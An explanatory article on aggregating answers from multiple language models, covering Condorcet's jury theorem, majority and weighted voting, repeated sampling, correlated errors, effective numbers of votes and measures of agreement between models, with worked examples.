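# Crowds of language models as forecasters and moral judges, and the problem of shared errors

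## Why a majority can be more reliable than its members

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People ask these programs for facts, forecasts and moral judgments. Many models are available at little cost, so someone who doubts one model's answer can ask several. A model crowd is a group of different language models that are all asked the same question, together with a fixed rule for combining their answers into one.

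If nine models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent of one another, the majority answer is right 90.1% of the time. This figure comes from eighteenth-century mathematics and holds only under those conditions. Only experiments can show whether real models come close to it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern version in which a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The first condition, competence, is that each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is greater than one half. The second, independence, is that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that any other voter is right. If both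 conditions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

For n voters, with n odd to avoid ties, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. A particular two are right and the third wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and there are three such pairs, which makes 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives the rest of the table.

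| Independent voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 57.5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 59.3% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 60.8% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 62.1% | 9.9% |

The last column runs the wrong way. When each voter is more often wrong than right, a majority is worse than any one of them, and adding voters makes it worse still. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that makes the reason plain. Add two voters to a group of n = 2m + 1. The newcomers matter only if the existing vote is as close as it can be. They rescue a majority that is wrong by one vote if both of them are right, and they spoil a majority that is right by one vote if both of them are wrong. The net change in the probability of a correct majority is

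$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1} (1-p)^{m+1} (2p-1)$$

The sign of this product depends only on its last factor, 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. When p is above one half, the gains shrink as voters are added. At p = 0.7, going from one voter to three adds 8.4 percentage points to the majority's accuracy, while going from seven to nine adds 2.7.

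A group may also have to be very large before its majority is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the group needs about 160 members for its majority to be right 90% of the time. Model crowds seldom have more than a couple of dozen members, so those members need to be fairly accurate individually for the majority to be reliable.

Independent advisers can often disagree and still produce a reliable majority, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, even though at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61% of cases. The majority is less reliable when the margin is small. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, it is right 93.8% of the time overall,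 but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. When advisers are independent, only the difference in votes between the two sides matters, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, a two-to-nil vote from such advisers is also right 84.5% of the time.

Many tests for language models offer four or more options, and the competence condition is weaker when the group chooses the most common answer (the plurality). The Stanford entry reports a theorem by Christian List and Robert Goodin that requires only that independent voters be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. A large crowd of voters who are each right 30% of the time can therefore be almost always right, provided the other 70% of votes are spread over several wrong answers that each draw less than 30%. If the whole 70% goes to the same wrong answer, the crowd is almost always wrong.

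### Where the voters come from

Human jurors bring separate lives to the jury room. Language models have a more uniform upbringing. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together fix how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the program and adjust the parameters so that the words that actually come next become more probable. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, along with widespread mistakes. (Since a great many people wrote the text, one can regard even a single model as an aggregate of many people's judgments.)

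Developers then tune the model on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it shifts the answers toward what the raters liked.

Two companies can train their models separately and still produce models that resemble each other. Developers who want as much text as possible will gather much of the same material, because they all draw on the same public web and the same English Wikipedia. Raters at different companies may also reward similar answers. Outsiders can't easily establish how much text any two commercial models share, because companies seldom publish full lists of their training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that full independence is unattainable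 for models with overlapping training data, but it does not measure this. The same concern has long been raised about juries, since jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they all heard the same misleading witness.

### Asking one model often, or many models once

An easier way to collect nine votes is to ask one model nine times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so they can give different answers to the same question. Asking one model the same question many times and combining the answers is called repeated sampling. In its best-known form, self-consistency, the model writes out several chains of reasoning and a program returns the most common final answer. The early gains were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, scored 56.5%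 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with forty.

Repeated sampling satisfies independence better than any human jury could. Sasahara and colleagues point out that when one fixed model answers the same question repeatedly, with the same wording and settings, the answers are independent and each has the same chance p of being correct. But p can differ between questions, and a model's score on a whole test is the average of p over all of them. Suppose a model scores 70% because it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority vote then also scores 70%, however many samples are taken. If p is instead 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, the average is still 70%, and a majority of nine samples scores 75.0%. The 90.1% in the table is calculated with p at 0.7 on every question.

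Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, sampling 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Voting raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The formula predicts such losses wherever a model's most probable answer is wrong. The average still rose because a few questions had gains of up to 70 percentage points. These models are weak and the test is hard for them, so the proportions should not carry over to stronger models.

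Another difficulty is that samples from newer models may hardly vary. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and found that voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of the 30 items. Voting can also lower scores slightly. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the majority of three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.38, against 78.54 for a single call, because the same misreading of a scene tended to appear in at least two of the three runs.

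The reasoning that recent models write out before they answer may make their wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without such reasoning using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question coincided more often with reasoning. For the larger model on the science questions that Bahuguna used, they coincided 74% of the time with reasoning and 61% without. Wrong answers spread evenly over three wrong options would coincide a third of the time. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, and on the familiar mathematics problems the overall benefit from voting, as a share of the room left for improvement, was about the same with and without reasoning.

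Polling different models has an advantage over sampling one model repeatedly, because when one model's most common answer is wrong, another's may be right. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine different small models on 1,560 questions and reached 76.9%, about two points above the best of the nine. On the arithmetic questions, the crowd still beat that best model by 1.6 points when the model was given eight samples per question, though the margin of error just touches zero. The gain is real but modest, and it did not come from a plain majority vote. The paper's figures imply that simply counting the nine models' first choices would score roughly 63%, far below the best model.

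Some panels fall between the two designs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to sort speakers at city council meetings. All three were built on the same underlying model but were given different examples or stretches of audio. They were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best classifier. By the theorem, three independent voters with those accuracies would have reached 94.3%, a gain of nearly eight points.

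### Ways to combine the answers

Majority vote is easy to explain and reproduce, but *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) points out that it assumes every model deserves equal weight. Consider an independent panel with one member who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. Its majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than following the strong member alone. When independent voters choose between two options that are equally likely at the outset, the best rule gives each voter the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. In this panel the strong member's weight exceeds the other two weights combined, so the rule always follows that member. A voter with p below one half gets a negative weight, so a vote for one option counts as evidence for the other.

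Setting such weights requires knowing how good each voter is. Rozza and colleagues estimated this from the pattern of agreement among the models, without using the correct answers, and their weights did about as well as weights fitted to the correct answers. The estimate assumes that the models err independently once the true answer is fixed, so models that share mistakes could be rated as more reliable because they agree with one another.

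The usual ways to combine numerical forecasts and estimates are the mean (their sum divided by their count) and the median (the middle estimate once they are in order). The statistician Francis Galton made the median famous after a cattle fair in 1906, where visitors guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox and the middle guess fell within 0.8% of the truth. The mean has a counterpart to Condorcet's theorem. If the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean converges on the true value as their number grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy flags the last condition as the suspicious one. If every forecaster's estimates are ten points too high on average, the mean of a thousand forecasts will also be about ten points too high.

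Suppose five models put the chance that a bill will pass by June at 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 5%. The mean is 57% and the median is 70%. Without the 5% forecast, the mean would also be 70%, and the median would not change. The median's insensitivity to one outlying forecast is an advantage if that model misread the question, but a drawback if it alone had relevant information.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the bill passes, the median forecast scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and the mean forecast scores (1 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.185. If it fails, the median scores 0.49 and the mean about 0.325.

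Even when the members' errors are not independent, the mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the members' scores. In the example, the members' scores average 0.257 if the bill passes, while the mean forecast scores 0.185. The difference is exactly the variance of the five forecasts, so averaging five identical forecasts would bring no gain. The mean can still score worse than the best member, so "the crowd beat its average member" is a much weaker finding than it sounds.

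### What counts as the right answer

All of this arithmetic assumes that an answer can be correct or incorrect. A reference label is the answer a test counts as correct, and tests of language models use very different kinds of reference labels.

A later event is the cleanest standard for scoring answers. Whether the bill passes does not depend on any model's opinion, and a future outcome cannot have been in any model's training text. An answer key comes from experts or from a calculation, as with the science and arithmetic questions above. Keys can contain errors, and a key that has circulated on the internet may have been in a model's training text. Finally, researchers may ask a number of people and treat the most common reply as correct. A score against this human majority measures agreement with those people, and it measures accuracy only if they were right.

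For moral questions, the majority human answer is usually the only standard available for checking a crowd's answer. No later event will settle whether a doctor should lie to a frightened patient, and experts who wrote an answer key would be recording their own moral views. According to the Stanford entry, the controversial philosophical premise of all jury theorems is that there are facts about which answer is correct, and both the existence and the nature of such facts are disputed in morality. The entry adds that this premise requires no grand metaphysics, only a standard fixed independently of the vote. Moral norms that a society had constructed before the vote could be that standard.

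A survey taken before the models answer is fixed in that sense, and it is a good answer key for what most of these people think but a doubtful one for what one ought to do. A model crowd could score very well by reproducing the majority view of a society that is badly mistaken. Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework to questions with a ground truth for a related reason: a system that answers millions of queries and treats a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from its users.

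Even with a good answer key, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to fifteen models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues that anyone who rests a safety claim on a majority of models must address independence and measure the correlation between the models. Condorcet could assume that voters were accurate and independent, but researchers have to test how often language models are right on the kind of question at hand and whether their errors are independent enough for a vote to remove them.

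## What the theory predicts when voters share errors

A vote among models that share errors removes fewer mistakes than Condorcet's formula predicts. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same items, or take the same form, more often than they would if the models erred independently. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the correlation coefficient r between two voters' scores, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Two voters who err independently have r = 0, and two who are always right and wrong together have r = 1. If one tends to be right where the other is wrong, r is negative.

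### The effective number of votes

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Correlation weakens the cancelling, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let each of k voters have variance σ² (the average squared distance of a vote from its own mean), and let r be the mean correlation over all pairs. The variance of the sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average rσ² each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

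$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The average of n independent voters has variance σ²/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two variances equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With r = 0 this is k, and with r = 1 it is one vote, whatever the size of the panel. Nine voters with r = 0.39 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.39 no panel can count as more than about 2.6 independent votes.

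| Voters on the panel | r = 0.10 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Suppose nine models estimate a quantity, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 units. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 3.3 units. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.39, it is 6.8 units, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it below 6.2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of sources with dependent errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

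The effective number describes only the variance of an average, so it leaves out any bias that all the voters share. For yes-or-no votes, it describes how much the share of correct votes varies, not how often the majority is right. It would therefore be a mistake to round the 2.6 votes to three and look up the accuracy of three voters in Condorcet's table.

### Equal correlation, unequal majorities

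Two imaginary crowds show why. In both, every voter is right 70% of the time and every pair of voters has a correlation of about 0.57.

In the copying crowd, all the voters copy a single verdict on 57% of the questions, and that verdict is right 70% of the time. They vote independently on the other 43%. Any two voters are perfectly correlated on the copied questions and uncorrelated on the others, so r is 0.57. A very large crowd is almost always right when its members vote independently, so its overall accuracy is 0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 1, or about 83%.

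In the misled crowd, voters don't copy each other. Each is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, an average of 70%. Two voters are both right with probability 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.61, compared with 0.49 if their votes were independent. The difference of 0.12 is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, gives r = 0.57 again. A very large crowd of this kind is almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the hard quarter, so its accuracy is close to 75%, the upper limit for such a crowd of any size.

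An older model of dependence predicts even lower accuracy for the crowd. In the version that *Bridging Dependence* analyses, each voter follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, and the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters. The paper proves that r = π² in this model, so a correlation of 0.57 means that each voter follows the leader about 75% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by voting independently and judging correctly, which happens 17% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong too, and a very large crowd is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

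| Pattern of dependence (each voter right 70% of the time) | 3 voters | 9 voters | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 78.4% | 90.1% | nearly 100% |
| Copying crowd, r ≈ 0.57 | 73.6% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| Misled crowd, r ≈ 0.57 | 73.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Opinion leader, r ≈ 0.57 | 71.3% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

With an opinion leader, nine voters do slightly worse than three, because the extra voters mostly make the crowd more certain to do what the leader does. *Bridging Dependence* gives a sharp threshold for π, below which the crowd still approaches certainty of being right as it grows. For voters who are right 70% of the time on two-way choices, the threshold is about 0.29, a correlation of about 0.08. Above it, the majority follows the leader even when the leader is wrong.

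A majority is right whenever the share of correct votes exceeds one half. Competence fixes the mean of that share and correlation fixes its variance, but they don't determine how often it exceeds one half, which is why the three correlated crowds differ. In a very large misled crowd, the share is always close to 90% or 10%. In a very large copying crowd, it is 100%, about 70%, or zero.

The gap can be much wider than in these examples. Suppose that, as in the misled crowd, voters err independently on any given item. If their average competence is 70% and r is 0.57, the majority vote of a very large crowd can have an accuracy anywhere from about 52% to about 88%. Nearly the same crowd produces both extremes. Its members are always right on 52% of the items, always wrong on 12%, and right about half the time on the remaining 36%. The majority gets all of those remaining items wrong if members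 are right on them slightly less than half the time, and all of them right if members are right slightly more than half the time.

Small panels can even be less accurate than their individual members. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) assumes that every correlation among three or more voters is zero, which makes competence and pairwise correlation enough to determine the majority's accuracy. For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, with a pairwise correlation r of 0.57, the paper's formula gives the majority an accuracy of 64%. Exactly one voter is right 22% of the time, while exactly two are right only 5% of the time, so the majority overrules a correct dissenter far more often than it outvotes a mistaken one. The model doesn't apply to nine voters with this correlation, since it allows nine equally correlated voters an r of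 at most 0.25.

A positive mean correlation between members' errors suggests that a panel has fewer independent votes than members. Predicting the majority's accuracy also requires knowing how often most members are wrong on the same question.

### Common causes, and independence given the item

The members of the misled crowd never influence each other, but their votes are still heavily correlated. If a room of strangers is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, some will say yes because it is the country's largest city, even if they vote by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are statistically independent because they do not affect one another. Votes may also be correlated through a common cause, which is a factor that influences two or more of them. Voters may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts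 and methods. They may also share circumstances unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat, that impair everyone's judgment.

The obvious possible causes of shared errors among language models are a false claim in the web text that different developers train on and a question whose wording suggests the wrong reading.

The misled crowd's votes are independent on any single item but correlated across the whole test. On a given item, each voter has a fixed 10% or 90% chance of being wrong, so one voter's error doesn't change the chance for the others. Across the test, an error suggests that the item came from the hard quarter, so the other voters are much more likely to be wrong on it too.

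Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent. Across all items, the misled voters are competent, with 70% accuracy, but their votes are correlated. For any given item their votes are independent, but on the hard quarter of items each voter is right only 10% of the time, and a majority vote is right even less often. The Stanford entry describes this as a fundamental tension between the two conditions. Independence becomes plausible only when all the common causes of the votes are held fixed, and some settings of those causes will be misleading. The entry concludes that the two conditions are almost never justified together in realistic problems.

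Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the state of the world (the defendant's guilt or innocence) to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, and on many expert panels, the votes have a later common cause, which is the body of evidence that everyone has seen. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, notes that, as a result, even a very large population cannot be more reliable than the small set of sources on which all its members base their opinions. If every web page about a minor court case derives from one careless news report, then fifteen models that learned about the case from those pages provide no more evidence about it than that report does.

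In *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann replaced Condorcet's competence condition with a weaker one that allows for misleading items. Voters' competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, if voters are right 10% of the time on some items, they must be right 90% of the time on at least as many others. If this condition holds and votes are independent given their common causes, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy has a limit below certainty. That limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

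The misled crowd meets the condition, and its limit of 75% is the share of easy items. The crowd with an opinion leader does not meet it, because its members are right 17% of the time when the leader errs, and there are no items on which they are right 83% of the time to offset this. Its accuracy could therefore fall as it grew.

The Stanford entry discusses, with some scepticism, one possible way past the limit. If each voter produces new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests for a virus, a larger group adds evidence as well as more interpretations of the existing evidence. Even then, a peculiarity of the patient's body could spoil every test. Models that look things up before answering are more like the doctors than models that answer from memory, though a shared search engine would give them a new common cause. Forecasts face a further limit, because the evidence available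 in March may not settle what will happen in June.

### When a growing crowd still converges

Pivato proves that a large crowd can be almost certain to reach the right answer even when its members' errors are correlated, provided the correlation fades as the crowd grows. The theorem covers majority and plurality votes, averages, medians and many other rules, and it has three conditions.

- Each voter's expected vote must point to the correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, this means being right more than half the time, by some fixed margin.
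- The average variance of the votes may grow with the crowd, but more slowly than its size. Yes-or-no votes always satisfy this.
- The average covariance between the errors of different voters must shrink to zero as the crowd grows.

The reasoning extends the calculation behind the effective number of votes. The variance of an average is roughly the average variance divided by the number of voters, plus the average covariance. The first term approaches zero as the crowd grows. If the second does too, the average vote settles at its expected value, which lies on the correct side. Ladha had proved much the same in 1992 for majority votes between two options. The misled crowd fails the third condition because its average covariance stays at 0.12 however many voters join.

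If a panel's models come from only a few developers, shared errors limit how many independent votes it can be worth, however large it grows. Suppose five developers release models in equal numbers, and errors have a correlation of 0.6 between two models from the same developer and 0.3 between two from different developers. (These figures are invented.) In a very large panel, one pair in five comes from a single developer, so the mean correlation approaches 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the panel is never worth more than 2.8 independent votes. If models from different developers erred independently, the mean correlation would still approach 0.12, for a ceiling of about eight votes. With an unlimited number of developers but the original correlation of 0.3 between them, the ceiling would be 3.3.

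Pivato's results on social networks support the same conclusion. If voters are correlated only with their neighbours in a network, the crowd still converges as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the crowd. Most people's circle of acquaintances hardly grows when their country's population doubles. But if a panel of models is split equally among five developers, each model has about a fifth of the panel as neighbours, and that number doubles when the panel does. Adding models from the same few companies therefore cannot satisfy the theorem's condition. Adding models from new developers could, but only if their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of existing models, which is hard to achieve when companies train on the same public web.

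Negative correlation between voters' errors would help, and Pivato notes that a crowd cannot have too much of it. He suggests that a free press and adversarial trials may encourage it by exposing people to opposing views. Nothing similar arises by default among models trained on the same text and then tuned in similar ways.

### An error floor for panels of models

Theorems about limits do not say how accurate a particular panel can be. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a figure from a specific account of how language models come to err together. They use a Gaussian copula, a statistical device that ties yes-or-no events together through hidden scores that follow a bell curve. On each item, model j has a hidden score

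$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where U is common to all the models and ξ_j belongs to model j alone. One can think of U as how easy the item is. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that the model is right with probability α overall. The latent correlation ρ governs how much of the score the models share.

On an item with a given U, the models err independently, each with the same probability. In a very large panel the share of wrong answers settles at that probability, so the majority is wrong whenever the item is hard enough to push it above one half. This happens with probability

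$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The result is an error floor. Within this account no cleverer way of combining the answers can get below it, because the proof allows for the best possible rule. If all the models are right 75% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the floor is an error rate of 18%.

The latent correlation ρ is larger than r, the ordinary correlation between voters in whether they answer correctly. At 75% accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an r of about 0.35. At 70% accuracy, an r of 0.57 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.79, which puts the error floor at 28%, compared with 17% for the copying crowd and 25% for the misled crowd. The floor therefore depends on the assumption that shared difficulty follows a bell curve, as well as on the correlation.

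Turkmen and colleagues checked the assumption on twelve models, which judged 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The average latent correlation was 0.55. The fitting procedure ensures that the copula reproduces how often each pair of models erred together. The copula also came close to the observed number of items on which three, six or nine models were wrong at once, which is better evidence because the procedure did not use those counts.

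The gains from combining the models were small. The best panel, with five members, was wrong 16.3% of the time on average, while GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the statements in one of the runs. When the task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the models were right 91% to 96% of the time and the latent correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, the formula gives an error floor of 5.1% for models that are each right 94% of the time, compared with 6% for a single model, so combining them could reduce errors only slightly.

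Error rates rose again in the largest panels. The paper attributes this rise mainly to its method of combining answers, rather than to correlated errors. The method needs an estimate for every possible pattern of votes, but twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which seldom or never occur in the data.

### Spread among the members

A mean forecast's Brier score is better than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, and the same holds for the squared error of any numerical estimate. Let the forecasts be x₁ to x_k, their mean x̄, and the outcome y. Then

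$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition, where "ambiguity" means the last term, the spread of the forecasts. It follows from writing each member's error as the difference between its forecast and the mean forecast plus the difference between the mean forecast and the outcome, then squaring and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the forecasts' differences from their mean add up to zero.

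If one forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, another gives it 80%, and it passes, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.10 from the mean of 0.70, so the spread is 0.10² = 0.01. The crowd's squared error is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which equals (1 − 0.70)².

More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the spread. In the table, two other people replace the more doubtful forecaster.

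| Forecasts (the bill passes) | Mean error of the members | Spread | Error of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 80% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 40% quadruples the spread and makes the crowd much worse, while the one who says 100% leaves the spread unchanged and makes the crowd far better. Changing a member generally changes both terms of the identity, which holds for any numbers, even random forecasts. The identity therefore cannot show that adding diversity makes a crowd more accurate. Showing that would take an experiment that varies a panel's diversity while holding its members' accuracy fixed.

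A yes-or-no event has an outcome of 0 or 1, so forecasts cannot lie on opposite sides of the outcome, and their errors on a single event never cancel. If forecasts were scored by distance from the outcome instead of squared distance, the crowd's score on each event would equal the average of its members' scores. The benefit in the identity comes from squaring, which penalises one large miss more than several moderate ones that add up to the same distance.

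The decomposition is also related to the effective number of votes. If all members have the same bias and the same variance σ², the expected spread is (1 − 1/k)(1 − r)σ². Averaging can therefore remove at most a fraction 1 − r of the members' variance, or 61% when r is 0.39, and it removes none of the bias. Less correlated members improve the average if their bias and variance stay the same. But less correlated models are often weaker, and weak members can make a majority vote less accurate even when all members vote independently.

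Turkmen and colleagues found this trade-off on the medical statements. One of their selection rules rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap with models already on the panel. It soon added LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which were right only 66.0% and 66.8% of the time, and the panel's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Choosing the most accurate models gave 17.0%. The best result, 16.3%, came from a rule that added whichever model supplied the most new information about the correct answer. In a representative run, it picked five fairly accurate models from four developers.

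## How shared error is measured, and how the measures can mislead

Researchers estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth by comparing its members' answers question by question. They have several methods, which can give very different figures for the same answers. Suppose two models predict ten football matches. For each match, each model picks a home win (H), a draw (D) or an away win (A), and also states the probability of a home win.

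| Match | Result | Model 1's pick | Model 2's pick | Model 1's chance of H | Model 2's chance of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | H | H | H | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | H | H | H | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | A | A | A | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | A | A | A | 30% | 10% |
| 6 | H | H | D | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | A | H | A | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | H | A | A | 30% | 20% |
| 9 | D | H | H | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | D | H | A | 40% | 30% |

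Both models are right on the first five matches, and exactly one is right on each of the next two. Both are wrong on the last three, and they make the same wrong pick on matches 8 and 9.

### Five measures for one pair of models

Overall agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring it doesn't require an answer key. Here it is seven out of ten.

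Agreement when both are wrong is how often two models give the same answer on the questions they both miss, which here is two out of three. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure on multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, because two accurate models will share many right answers whether or not they are alike in other ways.

The phi correlation is the coefficient r from the previous section, applied to two records of right and wrong answers. Both models are right on 50% of the matches, while independent models with 60% accuracy would both be right on 36%. Phi is the difference, 0.14, divided by the variance of a single record, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives 0.58. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used phi to calculate the effective number of votes on a panel of models.

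For probabilities, one can correlate the signed errors (forecast minus outcome). On match 1, the errors are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Over all ten matches, the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.95. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applied this measure to three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

The fifth measure adjusts overall agreement for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

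$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models' answers match if one draws each answer from the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The expected agreement for two independent models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{m-1}\right)}$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, m is the number of options, and the last bar is an average over questions. The first term covers matching right answers. The second covers matching wrong ones, on the assumption that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly.

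If only the picks are known, each pick counts as a probability of 1. The observed agreement is then 0.70, the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.44, and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44) = 0.46. A CAPA of 0 would mean that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

| Measure | Value here | The question it is meant to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 70% | How often would a user get the same answer from both? |
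| Agreement when both are wrong | 67% | When both fail, do they fail in the same way? |
| Phi correlation | 0.58 | Do they fail on the same questions? |
| CAPA | 0.46 | Do they agree more than their accuracy explains? |
| Correlation of signed errors | 0.95 | Do their forecasts miss in the same direction, on the same events? |

### Accuracy and tempting wrong answers

Two models agree more often as their accuracy rises, even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so they will agree on at least that many. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%. High agreement may therefore mean only that both models are accurate.

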